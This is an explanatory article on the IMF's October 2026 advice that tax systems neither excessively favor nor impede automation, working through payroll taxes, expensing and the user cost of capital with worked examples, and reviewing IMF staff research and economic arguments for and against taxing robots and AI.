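# Georgieva's October 2026 call for tax systems that neither favor nor impede automation

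## How taxes enter a firm's choice between a worker and a machine

On 15 October 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that governments should have tax systems that do not excessively favor or impede automation. She listed this among measures for workers, along with training, unemployment insurance and a flexible labor market.

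Automation here means using machines or software, including AI, for tasks that people did before. A firm deciding whether to automate compares the yearly cost of employing a person with the yearly cost of owning or renting a machine that does the same work. Taxes affect both costs. Most of the tax rules involved have other purposes, since payroll taxes fund pensions and health care and depreciation rules help to measure profit. But together they can lead a firm to automate a task it would otherwise have left with a worker, or to keep a worker where a machine would otherwise have been cheaper. The figures below use US rates.

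### Taxes on a wage

A payroll tax is a tax on wages paid by the employer, the worker or both, often to fund social insurance. US employers pay 6.2% of each worker's wages for Social Security, the public pension system, and 1.45% for Medicare, the health insurance program for older people. They withhold another 7.65% from the worker's pay to match this total, according to *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates* from the IRS, the US tax authority. The Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of earnings in 2026, while the Medicare tax has no ceiling, so the employer's share is a smaller percentage of very high pay. On a salary of $300,000, it is about 5.3%.

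Unemployment insurance adds a smaller charge. The federal tax is 6% of the first $7,000 of a worker's wages. Employers can claim a credit for state unemployment taxes that cuts the rate to 0.6%, or $42 a year per worker (Tax Foundation, 2026). State rates vary by employer and rise after layoffs.

An employer pays $53,825 for a worker with a $50,000 salary, including the employer's 7.65% payroll tax. The worker has $46,175 left after their own share of payroll tax and before income tax. Economists call the gap between the employer's cost and the worker's take-home pay, as a share of that cost, the tax wedge on labor. Payroll taxes alone make the wedge about 14% here, and income tax widens it.

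The profit tax hardly affects the worker's side of the comparison. A firm deducts wages and its share of payroll tax in full in the year it pays them, so the profit tax reduces the revenue a worker brings in and the cost of employing that worker by the same percentage.

### Taxes on a machine

Machines get different tax treatment because they last for years. A firm pays tax on the profit a machine helps to earn (the federal rate for US corporations is 21%). Under ordinary rules, it may deduct the machine's price only over several years, and the amount it may deduct from taxable profit each year is called the depreciation allowance.

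Delay makes a deduction less valuable. Suppose a machine costs $225,000 and the law lets a firm deduct $45,000 a year for five years, starting in the year of purchase. If the firm discounts future money at 8% a year, those deductions are worth about $194,000 on the day it buys the machine, or 86 cents per dollar spent. Under expensing, the firm deducts the whole cost in the year of purchase, so the deduction is worth a full dollar per dollar spent.

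The 2025 reconciliation act, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made expensing permanent in the US for most equipment and software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). Without the act, firms could have expensed 40% of the cost in 2025, 20% in 2026 and nothing from 2027. Congress also extended expensing to factory buildings.

The tax on a machine also depends on how the firm finances it. The firm can deduct interest on a loan, up to a limit of 30% of its earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. It cannot deduct the return it owes its shareholders, who may also owe tax on dividends and capital gains. These shareholder taxes raise the return the firm has to earn to attract investors, but they don't fall equally on all shareholders. The model behind the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal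 Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) has an average tax rate of 19.5% on dividends, but taxable US shareholders hold only 24% of corporate stock in it, and foreigners hold 40%.

### The user cost of capital

To compare a machine's price with a worker's salary, a firm has to convert the one-time price into a yearly cost, called the user cost of capital. This is the yearly pre-tax return a machine must earn to be worth buying. The Congressional Research Service likens it to a rent paid for capital, just as a wage is paid for labor. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson developed the measure in the 1960s, and the U.S. Treasury starts its effective tax rate calculations with it.

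Four quantities determine it:

- r, the return that the firm's investors require
- d, the rate at which the machine wears out or loses value
- t, the profit tax rate
- z, the present value of the depreciation deductions per dollar spent (0.86 in the five-year case above)

One dollar of machine really costs the firm 1 − tz, because the deductions save it tz in tax. The machine then earns c in its first year, of which the firm keeps (1 − t)c, and these earnings shrink at the rate d as the machine wears out. Discounted at r, the whole stream is worth (1 − t)c / (r + d). The machine just pays for itself when that equals its cost of 1 − tz, which gives the user cost per dollar of machine:

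c = (r + d)(1 − tz) / (1 − t)

With expensing, z is 1, so 1 − t appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. This leaves c = r + d, the machine's cost without a profit tax. In effect, the government refunds a share t of the price at once and collects the same share of the machine's later earnings. The same cancellation occurs in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models firms that choose how much work to automate. A proportional tax on profit leaves each firm maximizing 1 − t times its old profit, so the amount of automation that was best before the tax is still best.

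Expensing removes the tax on a machine that earns just enough to cover its user cost. Any earnings above that are economic rent, meaning profit beyond the return needed to make the investment worthwhile, and the firm still pays tax on that rent at the full rate.

If deductions instead match actual wear, and inflation is ignored, z equals d / (r + d) and the formula becomes c = r / (1 − t) + d, so the tax applies in full to the required return. Economists summarize these effects with the marginal effective tax rate, which is the share of the return on a barely worthwhile investment that goes to tax after all deductions. At the firm level, it equals (c − d − r) / (c − d). This rate is zero with expensing and t when deductions match wear.

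People often use the marginal effective tax rate, which describes investments, to compare one asset with another. Such comparisons do not include the worker. For example, a January 2025 presentation by the IMF's Era Dabla-Norris, *AI and Role of Fiscal Policies*, compared the rates on software and computer hardware with the rate on buildings.

Loss of value accounts for much of the user cost of the assets that automation relies on. The Congressional Research Service assumes that general industrial equipment loses about 11% of its value a year, computing equipment 27%, custom software 38% and prepackaged software 71%. Taxes therefore have a limited effect on the yearly cost of software. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 act lowered the user cost to corporations by 1.7% for prepackaged software, 2.5% for equipment and 15.5% for factory buildings, which last for decades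 and had not qualified for expensing before.

A firm that subscribes to an AI system has no machine to depreciate and deducts the fee like any other running cost. The formula still applies to the provider, whose fees have to cover the user cost of its own servers and software.

### A worked example

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and a $225,000 machine can do the same work. Investors require an 8% annual return, and the machine loses 15% of its value each year. Without taxes, the machine costs 23% of $225,000, or $51,750, a year. The worker costs $1,750 less, so the firm hires the worker.

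With the employer's payroll tax of 7.65%, the worker costs $53,825. The machine still costs $51,750 if the firm can expense it, so the firm buys the machine and saves $2,075 a year, although nothing about the worker or the machine has changed.

Less generous deductions raise the cost of the machine. With a profit tax of 21%, the formula gives these results, to set against the worker's $53,825:

| Deductions for the machine | z | Yearly cost of the machine | Marginal effective tax rate (firm level) |
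|---|---|---|---|
| Whole price at once (expensing) | 1 | $51,750 | 0% |
| Spread out, but faster than wear | 0.85 | $53,813 | 10.3% |
| In step with wear | 0.65 | $56,535 | 21% |

At z = 0.85, the worker and the machine differ in cost by only $12, so the firm could choose either. Taxes still favor the machine in this case, since the worker was clearly cheaper before taxes. When deductions match the rate at which the machine wears out, the firm again chooses the worker.

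Taxes can change the firm's choice in this example because the worker and the machine cost nearly the same before tax. The firm would choose the machine in every row of the table if it cost $30,000 a year before tax, and the worker in every row if it cost $80,000. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, apply this idea in a model of the whole economy. The model ranks tasks by how good people are at them relative to machines, and firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. Taxes on labor and capital change wages and the rental price of machines, which shifts the cutoff between tasks done by people and tasks done by machines but doesn't reassign tasks far from it.

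Average tax rates suggest that taxes could shift firms' choices considerably toward machines. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) puts the average rates in the European Union at 37.0% on labor and 19.6% on capital, and Acemoglu and colleagues measured a wider gap in the US under earlier law. But these rates measure what governments collect, and a tax on wages makes workers more expensive to employ only if the employer bears it.

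### Who bears the payroll tax

The incidence of a tax is who ends up poorer because of it, regardless of who sends the money to the government. The example so far assumes the employer bears the whole payroll tax. Suppose instead that wages have adjusted and the same worker now earns $46,447. The employer adds 7.65%, or $3,553, bringing the total back to $50,000. The expensed machine still costs $51,750, so the firm hires the worker, just as it would without taxes. Taxes no longer favor the machine, even though the employer still sends the 7.65% to the government.

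If deductions are also slow (z = 0.85), taxes now favor the worker, who costs $50,000 against $53,813 for the machine. If the machine is expensed instead, the firm goes back to hiring once the wage drops below about $48,070, a little more than half of the drop needed to absorb the entire tax.

Standard theory suggests that workers bear employers' payroll taxes through lower wages, because over time firms can change how many people they employ more easily than most people can change whether they work. Official statistics often follow this theory. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), for example, counts employers' payroll taxes as part of workers' labor income. That is an accounting convention, and there is little direct evidence that workers bear the tax. Quinby, Wettstein and colleagues write in *Who Pays the Employer Share of the Payroll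 Tax?* that economic analyses of Social Security proposals typically make the same assumption, but that the true incidence is unclear. Carloni (2021) adds in *Revisiting the Extent to Which Payroll Taxes Are Passed Through to Employees* that the existing US evidence does not generally apply to changes in federal payroll taxes.

Some evidence, however, suggests that payroll taxes reduce hiring rather than earnings. Guo (2023), in *Payroll Tax Incidence*, studied the unemployment insurance taxes that some states raised in 2010 and 2011 to refill their trust funds after the recession. She compared employers with a history of layoffs, which were likely to face the top rates, in nine states where the maximum tax rose by an average of $378 per worker and eight states where it barely changed. Earnings hardly changed, but employment growth fell by 0.43 percentage points over the year for each extra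 $100 of tax per worker because firms hired fewer people. The effect was strongest for young and low-paid workers.

These employers behaved much like the firm in the first version of the example, at least in hiring less. Guo's outcomes are jobs and earnings, so they don't show whether the employers bought machines instead. The result is also hard to apply to the 7.65%. Unemployment tax rates vary by employer, so a firm that cut wages to cover its higher rate could lose staff to a competitor with a lower one. Social Security and Medicare tax rates are the same for every employer and the taxes have been in place for decades, which gives wages more room and time to adjust.

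A different objection concerns the textbook rule that it makes no difference whether the employer or the worker pays the tax to the government. Alemán-Pericón, Mimani and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Incidence Neutrality of Employer and Employees Social Contributions, Again* that the rule breaks down for percentage taxes. In their simulation, a 20% tax on employers lowers employment by 6.23%, and a 20% tax on workers lowers it by 7.58%. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A worker who pays the 20% keeps 80 cents of each dollar the employer spends. If the employer pays it on top of the wage, the worker gets $1 of every $1.20 spent, or about 83 cents per dollar. At 7.65%, the difference is about half a cent, too little to matter in the example.

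Alemán-Pericón and colleagues review research on when wages adjust to payroll taxes. In Colombia, wage floors kept employers from passing payroll tax increases on to workers. A large payroll tax cut for young workers did not raise their wages and led firms to employ more of them. Across a panel of rich countries, by contrast, workers bore the full tax when it entitled them to well-defined benefits, and much less of it when it did not. Social Security pensions depend on a worker's past earnings, so workers probably bear the Social Security tax, which is the larger part of the US payroll tax. Employers cannot cut the pay of a minimum-wage worker to offset the tax, so in that case the tax is more likely to favor the machine.

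### What the example leaves out

The worker's side of the comparison omits income tax, whose effect also depends on who bears it. If workers accept lower take-home pay, the tax doesn't change the employer's cost. If they demand higher gross pay or stop working, hiring becomes more expensive and the firm has more reason to choose the machine.

The example also assumes that the machine and the worker produce the same amount, which is rare. If the machine did a tenth more work, the cost of using it to match the worker's output would fall to about $47,000, and the firm would buy it with or without taxes. Repairs, electricity and the time spent checking its work would raise that cost. For many firms, these differences in output and running costs will be larger than any difference due to taxes.

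A firm can also deduct the interest on money it borrows to buy the machine. If it borrows about a third of the price at 6.8%, which is close to what the Congressional Research Service assumes for corporations, the deduction saves it roughly $1,040 a year at a 21% tax rate. Combined with expensing, this lowers the machine's cost to about $50,710. That is less than the $51,750 it would cost without taxes, so the tax system subsidizes the purchase. A worker whose wage has fallen to offset the payroll tax would still be $710 cheaper.

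## What Georgieva and the IMF argue

Georgieva's article is mostly about the AI investment boom and its risks, but she discusses taxes in three places. First, she asks governments to reexamine their medium-term plans for public finances because AI may raise growth but could also "reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base" (the incomes, purchases or assets that a government taxes). Second, in discussing AI adoption, she recommends modernizing tax systems so that firms can open and close more easily. The third is her advice on automation, which she includes among measures for workers.

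The other measures on that list, such as retraining and unemployment insurance, mostly help people change jobs, and the tax advice fits this approach. A heavy tax on automation would keep people in jobs that machines could do more cheaply, while generous tax breaks for it would push people out of jobs they could still do more cheaply than machines.

Georgieva gives this advice even though she sees "no apparent impact on the job market" from AI so far. She cites IMF research that about 40% of jobs worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, are exposed to AI. Her closest evidence of harm comes from Asia and the Pacific, where demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 10%, while demand for workers who can use AI has grown.

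### How much is "excessively"?

A tax system that was strictly neutral between workers and machines would not change any firm's choice between them. Georgieva asks for less, since a system can favor automation somewhat without favoring it excessively. In the first version of the worked example above, taxes add $3,825 to the cost of the worker and nothing to the cost of the machine, which is enough to change the firm's choice. A strictly neutral system could not do this, but Georgieva's wording might allow it, because she sets no threshold and names no tax break that she considers excessive.

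IMF staff used similar wording before her. One takeaway from Dabla-Norris's 2025 presentation was to avoid "excessive tax incentives for labor-displacing automation". The presentation drew on *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, a June 2024 paper by Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, which is the fullest account of the reasoning behind the advice. The paper belongs to a series that gives its authors' views and not the IMF's official position.

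Brollo and colleagues argue that the harm from a tax distortion depends on how disruptive AI turns out to be. If AI displaces many workers quickly, tax breaks that speed up displacement are especially harmful, but if it displaces few, the greater danger is a tax system that holds back useful investment. Nobody knows which will happen, so a government cannot work out in advance exactly how much tax incentive is too much.

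Governments also have reasons to accept some unequal treatment, whatever happens to jobs. They often give tax breaks for research because other firms benefit from the results, and these breaks can make software or patents cheaper than other investments. Strict neutrality would require governments to give up such breaks or offset them elsewhere.

### Georgieva's other remarks in 2026

Georgieva had raised the subject early in 2026 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Channel Africa's *IMF Chief urges policymakers to prepare for AI’s economic disruption, opportunities* paraphrases her as saying that tax systems must avoid encouraging automation at the expense of people. The paraphrase does not include a warning against impeding automation, as the October article does. The difference may come from the paraphrasing, but the October wording is closer to the 2024 staff paper, which warns against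 both favoring and impeding automation.

In August, Georgieva told reporters that there were "significant unknowns" about AI's future impact and that governments faced mounting fiscal pressure, according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026).

She was more dramatic about jobs at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok on 12 October, where she called AI's effect "a slow-moving tsunami". The Irish Times used the phrase as its headline (*‘A slow-moving tsunami’*, 2026). She also warned that AI could tilt the economy toward capital and away from labor. This claim is about who earns the income, and it would hold even if governments taxed wages and profits at the same rate.

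The IMF meetings also included a panel called "Rethinking Taxation for the AI Era". According to the Thai outlet bangkokbiznews (2026), the panel covered broader questions than Georgieva's sentence did, including whether to tax labor or capital more, where to tax the profits of large technology companies, and whether to charge special taxes on computing power, energy or AI subscriptions. Adrian Brown, the founder of the Windfall Trust, presented simulations in which governments lose revenue as AI replaces workers. He also pointed out that a firm may save on wages at home while paying an AI developer abroad, so the country that loses the wage taxes may not be able to tax the developer's profit. The outlet summed up the dilemma by saying that a tax to slow automation might soften the effect on jobs but would delay gains in productivity and wages.

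The day after her article appeared, Georgieva said of AI's effect on jobs that "the net impact is positive", as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*. But she expected many of the new jobs to be in services that "don't pay a lot", and gave the example of young people serving coffee who would once have gone into routine professional work. Workers who move to lower-paid jobs pay less tax, so the tax base can shrink even if total employment does not fall. In her address to the meetings the same day, she urged finance ministers to cut deficits and spoke of "a heavy load of public debt", according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026).

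These arguments were not a call for a tax on AI. In November, *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (Mann, 2026) still described the IMF as proposing no such tax but warning that AI may shrink taxable income.

### The claim that labor is taxed more than capital

The IMF's condensed version of Georgieva's article does not claim that governments tax labor more heavily than capital. Within the IMF's work, that claim comes from the 2024 staff paper. Readers could easily infer it from the warning about the tax base, because a shift from wages to profits reduces revenue most clearly where profits face the lower rate.

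Brollo and colleagues compared the average tax rates on labor and capital, which are the taxes governments collect on each kind of income as a share of that income. In advanced economies, the two rates were similar in the early 1980s. The rate on labor then rose while the rate on capital fell, and by 2018 the gap was almost 10 percentage points. In Canada, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US, the rate on capital fell significantly. In France and Italy, the gap grew mainly because the rate on labor rose.

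Poorer countries generally tax capital more than labor, because personal income tax often reaches few people there and corporate tax matters more. They tax both less than rich countries do. The claim therefore does not hold worldwide, even in the IMF's own figures.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a tax on capital. Brollo and colleagues left out property and wealth taxes because they wanted a measure closer to the taxes that affect firms' decisions to automate. Including those taxes would raise the rate on capital and narrow the gap.

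### How the staff paper measures tax bias

To find out whether tax systems encourage automation, Brollo and colleagues calculated the marginal effective tax rate on three kinds of asset they considered labor-saving: purchased software, computer hardware, and intellectual property such as patents bought from other firms. They then subtracted the rate on buildings. A negative result means the tax system favors the labor-saving asset over buildings.

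They chose buildings for comparison because offices and factories generally make workers more productive, while software more often replaces them. One study they cite puts the elasticity of substitution between software and labor at 1.7, which means if software becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, firms use about 1.7% more of it relative to labor. Hardware tends to replace low-skilled workers and complement high-skilled ones.

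An example shows how the measure works. Suppose a country taxes profit at 25%, investors require an 8% return, and firms pay for everything with shareholders' money. A building loses 3% of its value a year, and software loses 38%, the rate that the Congressional Research Service assumes for custom software. The formula in the previous section then gives these rates under invented deduction rules:

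| Asset | When the firm deducts the cost | Marginal effective tax rate | Difference from the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Equal parts over 25 years | 20% | – |
| Software | Equal parts over 10 years | 35% | +15 points |
| Software | Equal parts over 5 years | 21% | +1 point |
| Software | All at once (expensing) | 0% | −20 points |

The tax on profit is 25% in every row. A government that makes firms deduct the cost of software over ten years discourages them from buying it, even if unintentionally, because the software loses most of its value long before the deductions end. Allowing firms to expense software but not buildings strongly encourages them to buy software.

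### Results by country

Brollo and colleagues had 2022 data on software and hardware for 85 economies, most of which taxed both assets more heavily than buildings. The exceptions included Germany, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and the US, whose tax systems tended to favor software and hardware. Brollo and colleagues therefore write that tax incentives for displacing labor are common in "several" advanced economies, and that obstacles to labor-saving investment are more common in developing ones. Intellectual property, by contrast, had a tax advantage almost everywhere, probably because governments wanted to encourage innovation.

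The split between richer and poorer countries is partly deliberate. The US introduced full expensing for software and hardware in 2018, and Germany took a similar approach in 2021. Officials who offer such tax breaks usually believe that investment in equipment does more for growth than investment in buildings. Brollo and colleagues say less about why poorer countries discourage software. Judging from the table above, the reason may be that a country that never introduced faster deductions for software will tend to tax it heavily, because software loses value so quickly.

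Among countries that reformed their rules between 2017 and 2022, the median country's tax treatment of software became about 0.8 percentage points more generous relative to buildings, and its treatment of hardware became about 3 points more generous.

These results are limited evidence about automation. They leave out payroll taxes, so a country can appear to discourage software and still make a worker more expensive than the software that could replace them. The asset categories are also broad. Brollo and colleagues treat machinery as generally complementary to labor, so their comparison leaves out industrial robots, and "software" covers both programs that help workers and programs that replace them.

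Comparing software with buildings can also produce odd results. When the 2025 US act extended expensing to factory buildings, software's tax advantage over those buildings shrank or disappeared. But the act did not make software more expensive, so it gave a firm choosing between software and a clerk no new reason to choose the clerk.

Brollo and colleagues also looked for a link between tax rates and the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers. In advanced economies, a corporate tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with a labor share about 0.1 points lower, but the estimate was only weakly significant, and they found no such link in poorer countries. A top personal income tax rate one point higher was associated with a labor share 0.11 points lower. Between 2005 and 2018, average corporate rates in their advanced economies fell by 3.8 points and top personal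 rates rose by 1.8, which together would imply a fall in the labor share of just under 0.6 points. Tax changes may therefore explain some of the shift in income toward capital, but a correlation across countries is not proof that they caused it.

### Why the staff paper rejects a tax on AI

Brollo and colleagues want governments to reconsider tax breaks that favor labor-displacing assets, but they advise against a special tax on AI. Their main economic objection is that such a tax would slow investment and productivity growth, including where AI helps workers.

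They also doubt that governments could design one. Tax law sorts assets by features such as how long they last, which are poor indicators of whether an asset replaces workers. The same AI system might replace one firm's translators and help another firm's translators work faster. If the law taxed one kind of software more than a similar kind, sellers would relabel their products. Firms could also move AI systems abroad or buy AI services from another country. An IMF blog post based on the paper, which IPS News republished, adds that a chatbot cannot pay a tax and that "only people can do that".

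The practical objections apply more strongly to a tax specifically on AI than to changes in existing rules. A government can lengthen the deduction period for all software without deciding which programs replace workers. Brollo and colleagues acknowledge that high effective tax rates on labor-saving assets can act like an automation tax, and that most countries already have such rates. They consider these rates a crude tool because they also raise the cost of software that helps workers.

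They also do not rule out an automation tax. In their simulations, a temporary tax improves welfare when displaced workers face large costs in moving to new jobs, and they write that the case for taxing AI is stronger if AI proves more disruptive than past automation.

### The production-efficiency theorem

Brollo and colleagues begin their case against taxing AI with a theorem that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971 in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production*. The theorem concerns a government that cannot raise its revenue by charging each person a fixed sum, which would not distort anyone's choices. The government has to tax things like purchases and wages instead, which affects how much people buy and work.

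Diamond and Mirrlees proved that, under certain assumptions, a government should not distort firms' choices, even when it already distorts many other choices. Under the best available tax system, the economy still produces as much as it can from the labor and other resources that people supply. The government should therefore tax transactions between households and firms, but not the things that firms buy from one another.

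A robot tax is an extra tax on machines or software, imposed because they replace workers. Suppose that providing a machine takes $50,000 of resources a year, and a robot tax raises its price to $55,000. Firms stop buying machines when one more would save them less than $55,000 in labor. At that point, one more machine would use $50,000 of resources and free labor worth $55,000 to other firms. The tax therefore prevents the economy from producing $5,000 more.

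The proof shows that households can gain from recovering this lost output. The government can abolish the robot tax and adjust its taxes on purchases and wages so that households face the same prices and take-home pay as before. Households then buy the same goods and work the same hours, but the economy can now produce more than they use. The government can use this extra capacity to lower the tax on something people buy, which makes some people better off and nobody worse off. A tax system that includes the robot tax therefore cannot be the best available.

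The argument needs several assumptions:

- The government can set a separate tax rate for every good and every kind of labor. Otherwise it may be unable to keep everyone's prices and take-home pay unchanged when it abolishes the robot tax.
- Firms earn no economic rent, or the government taxes all of it away. If households kept some of this rent, changing what firms pay would also change household incomes.
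- Markets are competitive, firms impose no uncompensated costs on others, and workers who lose one job can find another at the going wage.

All of these assumptions are doubtful for AI. Governments tax income without knowing whether someone does routine or nonroutine work, AI companies may earn large rents, and displaced workers can spend months without a job. Models that support a robot tax generally drop at least one of the assumptions. The theorem is still useful because it puts the burden on supporters of such a tax to show which assumption fails and why the tax would be a good remedy.

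The theorem does not require equal taxes on workers and machines, so a tax system can satisfy it without being neutral between them. A payroll tax makes labor cost firms more than households receive, but production can stay efficient as long as all firms pay the same price for the same labor. People may work less because of the tax, and firms may use more machines as a result, but the theorem allows for this. Brollo and colleagues conclude from it only that all kinds of capital should face the same marginal effective tax rate.

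### Does the IMF's advice on expensing fit?

Ten days before Georgieva's article, the IMF released findings that seem to point the other way, from the October 2026 *Fiscal Monitor*, its regular report on public finances. According to David Lawder of Reuters, a typical corporate income tax adds an average of 15 to 20% to the cost of capital, partly because firms cannot fully recover the cost of their investments through deductions. The IMF calculates that if governments let firms deduct investment costs immediately and kept taxing economic rents, the capital stock would eventually be 6.4% larger in advanced economies and 8.2% larger in low-income ones. Output would rise by 2.1 to 2.7%.

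The theorem's logic also appears in other parts of the *Fiscal Monitor*. The IMF warns that a value-added tax becomes a tax on production when firms cannot reclaim the tax they pay on inputs, and it estimates that fixing this would raise welfare by an average of 0.26% of GDP.

Immediate deduction, or expensing, is the tax break that led the firm in the earlier example to replace its worker. Investors in that example require $18,000 a year on a $225,000 machine. If the cost of capital means this required return, as in the staff paper, an increase of 15 to 20% adds $2,700 to $3,600, and the machine costs between $54,450 and $55,350 a year. The worker costs $53,825 including payroll tax, so the firm hires the worker. Expensing removes a distortion in investment, but it also brings the machine's cost back down to $51,750, so the firm automates.

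The IMF's best answer is that expensing on its own removes a tax rather than granting a favor, because it makes a machine cost what it would cost without taxes. In countries where corporate tax now discourages firms from buying software, expensing would remove an obstacle to automation, which is half of what Georgieva asks for. If it also covered buildings, it would end the bias that the staff paper measures, because every asset would be taxed at a rate of zero. Expensing for equipment alone would not be neutral, and neither would expensing combined with interest deductions, which can turn the tax into a subsidy.

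Expensing also preserves a source of revenue, because it leaves the full tax on economic rents in place, including the rents of AI companies. This helps reconcile the *Fiscal Monitor* with the staff paper, in which Brollo and colleagues call for stronger taxes on capital income and suggest an additional tax on excess profits. A government could stop taxing the ordinary return on a machine at the firm level and still collect more from capital overall by taxing rents, dividends and capital gains.

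The two pieces of advice are compatible if wages have fallen enough to absorb the payroll tax. The worker in the example then costs $50,000, and the firm hires the worker whether or not it can expense the machine. If employers bear the payroll tax, expensing leaves the worker taxed but not the machine, and the IMF needs a further measure to keep the system from favoring automation. One such measure in the staff paper is targeted tax credits for workers or employers. Brollo and colleagues say a general cut in labor taxes may be too expensive, and they note that credits reduce displacement only if they lower what employers pay for labor.

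The timing of a move to expensing is harder to reconcile with the view of Brollo and colleagues. They see high effective tax rates on software as a rough substitute for an automation tax, which they think could help if AI displaces workers quickly. Expensing would remove that substitute in most countries just as firms adopt AI. The projected output gains are little help in judging the risk to workers. In both groups of countries, the gains are about a third of the increase in capital, which is what a standard production model gives when capital earns a third of income and employment stays the same. If the IMF calculated them that way, it assumed that workers displaced by the extra machines find other jobs.

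## The case for taxing automation

A tax system neutral between workers and machines would let firms automate whenever a machine was cheaper before tax. Supporters of a tax on automation think this would still produce too much automation, or produce it too fast. Many of them also believe that existing taxes favor machines, but a government could fix that by making taxes neutral. To justify going beyond neutrality, they need a reason to set aside the production-efficiency theorem, and several economic models provide one.

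### From robot taxes to token taxes

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the robot tax famous in a February 2017 interview with the news site Quartz. He said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so if a robot does the same job, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level" (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). He expected robots to take over warehouse work and driving within 20 years, and was willing to use taxes to "slow down the speed" of automation (World Economic Forum, 2017).

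Taken literally, this would more than offset the payroll tax in the earlier example. The worker and the employer together pay $7,650 in payroll taxes on a $50,000 salary. If the machine's owner owed the same amount, the machine would cost $59,400 a year and the worker $53,825, a gap of $5,575. The gap before taxes was $1,750, and charging the owner only the employer's half, $3,825, would restore it.

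Governments have done little to tax automation. The day before Gates's interview appeared, EU lawmakers rejected a proposal to tax robot owners to pay for retraining. South Korea reduced a tax credit for investment in automation. Many people call this the first robot tax, although it imposed no new tax. Nevada put an excise tax on transport companies that use self-driving vehicles, and the Swiss canton of Geneva considered a tax on shops that install automated checkouts.

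Gates returned to the subject in an August 2026 essay, proposing a tax on AI tokens as well as robots. Tokens are the units of text or other data that AI models process, and AI companies often charge by the token. According to Fortune (2026), Gates argued that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" because employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually write off the cost of a robot immediately. He also suggested phasing AI into some occupations over years or decades, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026).

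A token tax is one form of compute tax, a tax on the computing power used to build or run AI. PYMNTS describes two versions, one paid by companies that operate data centers and the other by businesses and consumers according to the tokens they use. Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, supports a tax on AI and wants the revenue to go directly to the public. Some people in the industry are also open to the idea. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10% tax on its tokens, as Osmonbekov reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

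### Costs that firms ignore

When a firm automates a job, the displaced worker bears a loss that does not appear in the firm's accounts. A supplier bears the same kind of loss when a firm switches to a competitor, so the loss alone does not make automation inefficient. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that automation is inefficient when displaced workers have little ability to borrow and, contrary to the theorem's assumption, cannot move straight to another job at the going wage.

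Their model has two occupations with equal numbers of workers, and machines can do the work of only one. Firms choose how much to automate, and automation lowers wages in that occupation and raises them in the other. Workers in the automated occupation want to switch but get the chance only at random. Some spend time unemployed or retraining first, and everyone who switches becomes permanently less productive because some of their skills don't apply to the new job.

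Displaced workers' income falls and later partly recovers. They can't borrow against the recovery, so they cut spending when their income is lowest, and a dollar now is worth much more to them than a dollar in five years. Firms use the market interest rate to weigh the early costs of automation against its later gains, and that rate reflects the preferences of people who can save and borrow freely.

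Suppose slightly less automation would give a displaced worker $1,000 more this year and $1,217 less in five years, with the opposite changes for someone in the other occupation. At an interest rate of 4%, the person in the other occupation breaks even. If the displaced worker would be willing to borrow at 10%, the later loss is equivalent to losing $756 today, so they come out $244 ahead. The tax works like a loan from people who can save to people who can't borrow. In the simple model, combining it with measures that affect how quickly workers change occupation helps displaced workers and harms nobody, so the argument holds even for a government that does not care about inequality.

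Beraja and Zorzi then fitted a more detailed version of their model to US data, including wages by occupation since 1980. The best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It slows automation, raising its half-life from 16 years to 22. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while workers in the other occupations lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The tax therefore does leave some people worse off in the more realistic version, and the overall gain is only 0.20%.

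According to Beraja and Zorzi, sufficiently generous transfers to displaced workers would be better than a tax on automation. But matching the benefit of the tax with wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per displaced worker, and the total would be orders of magnitude more than the US budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lose jobs to imports.

The argument applies less clearly to AI. Beraja and Zorzi note that language AI tends to affect skilled workers with higher incomes, who can borrow more easily than warehouse workers or cashiers. But the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who rejects most of Gates's remedies, accepts in GeekWire that the losses will reach young workers first. Young workers often have few savings, even in well-paid professions.

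*The AI Layoff Trap* identifies a different cost that firms ignore, and drops the theorem's assumption that firms impose no uncompensated costs on others. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them reduces other firms' sales. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 and AI can do the job for $15,000. In the paper's illustrative case, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each replacement then costs the industry $17,500 in sales. With ten equal competitors, the firm that automates saves $35,000 and loses only $1,750 in sales, so it goes ahead. Its rivals lose the other $15,750. With many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profit.

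A tax equal to the loss to rivals would correct this. Here that is $15,750 per job, which would more than double the cost of the AI. This tax is much larger than Beraja and Zorzi's, but it is not based on estimates. The calculation also assumes that business owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products. In the paper, some excess automation remains even when owners do spend there, but the more they spend, the smaller the tax should be.

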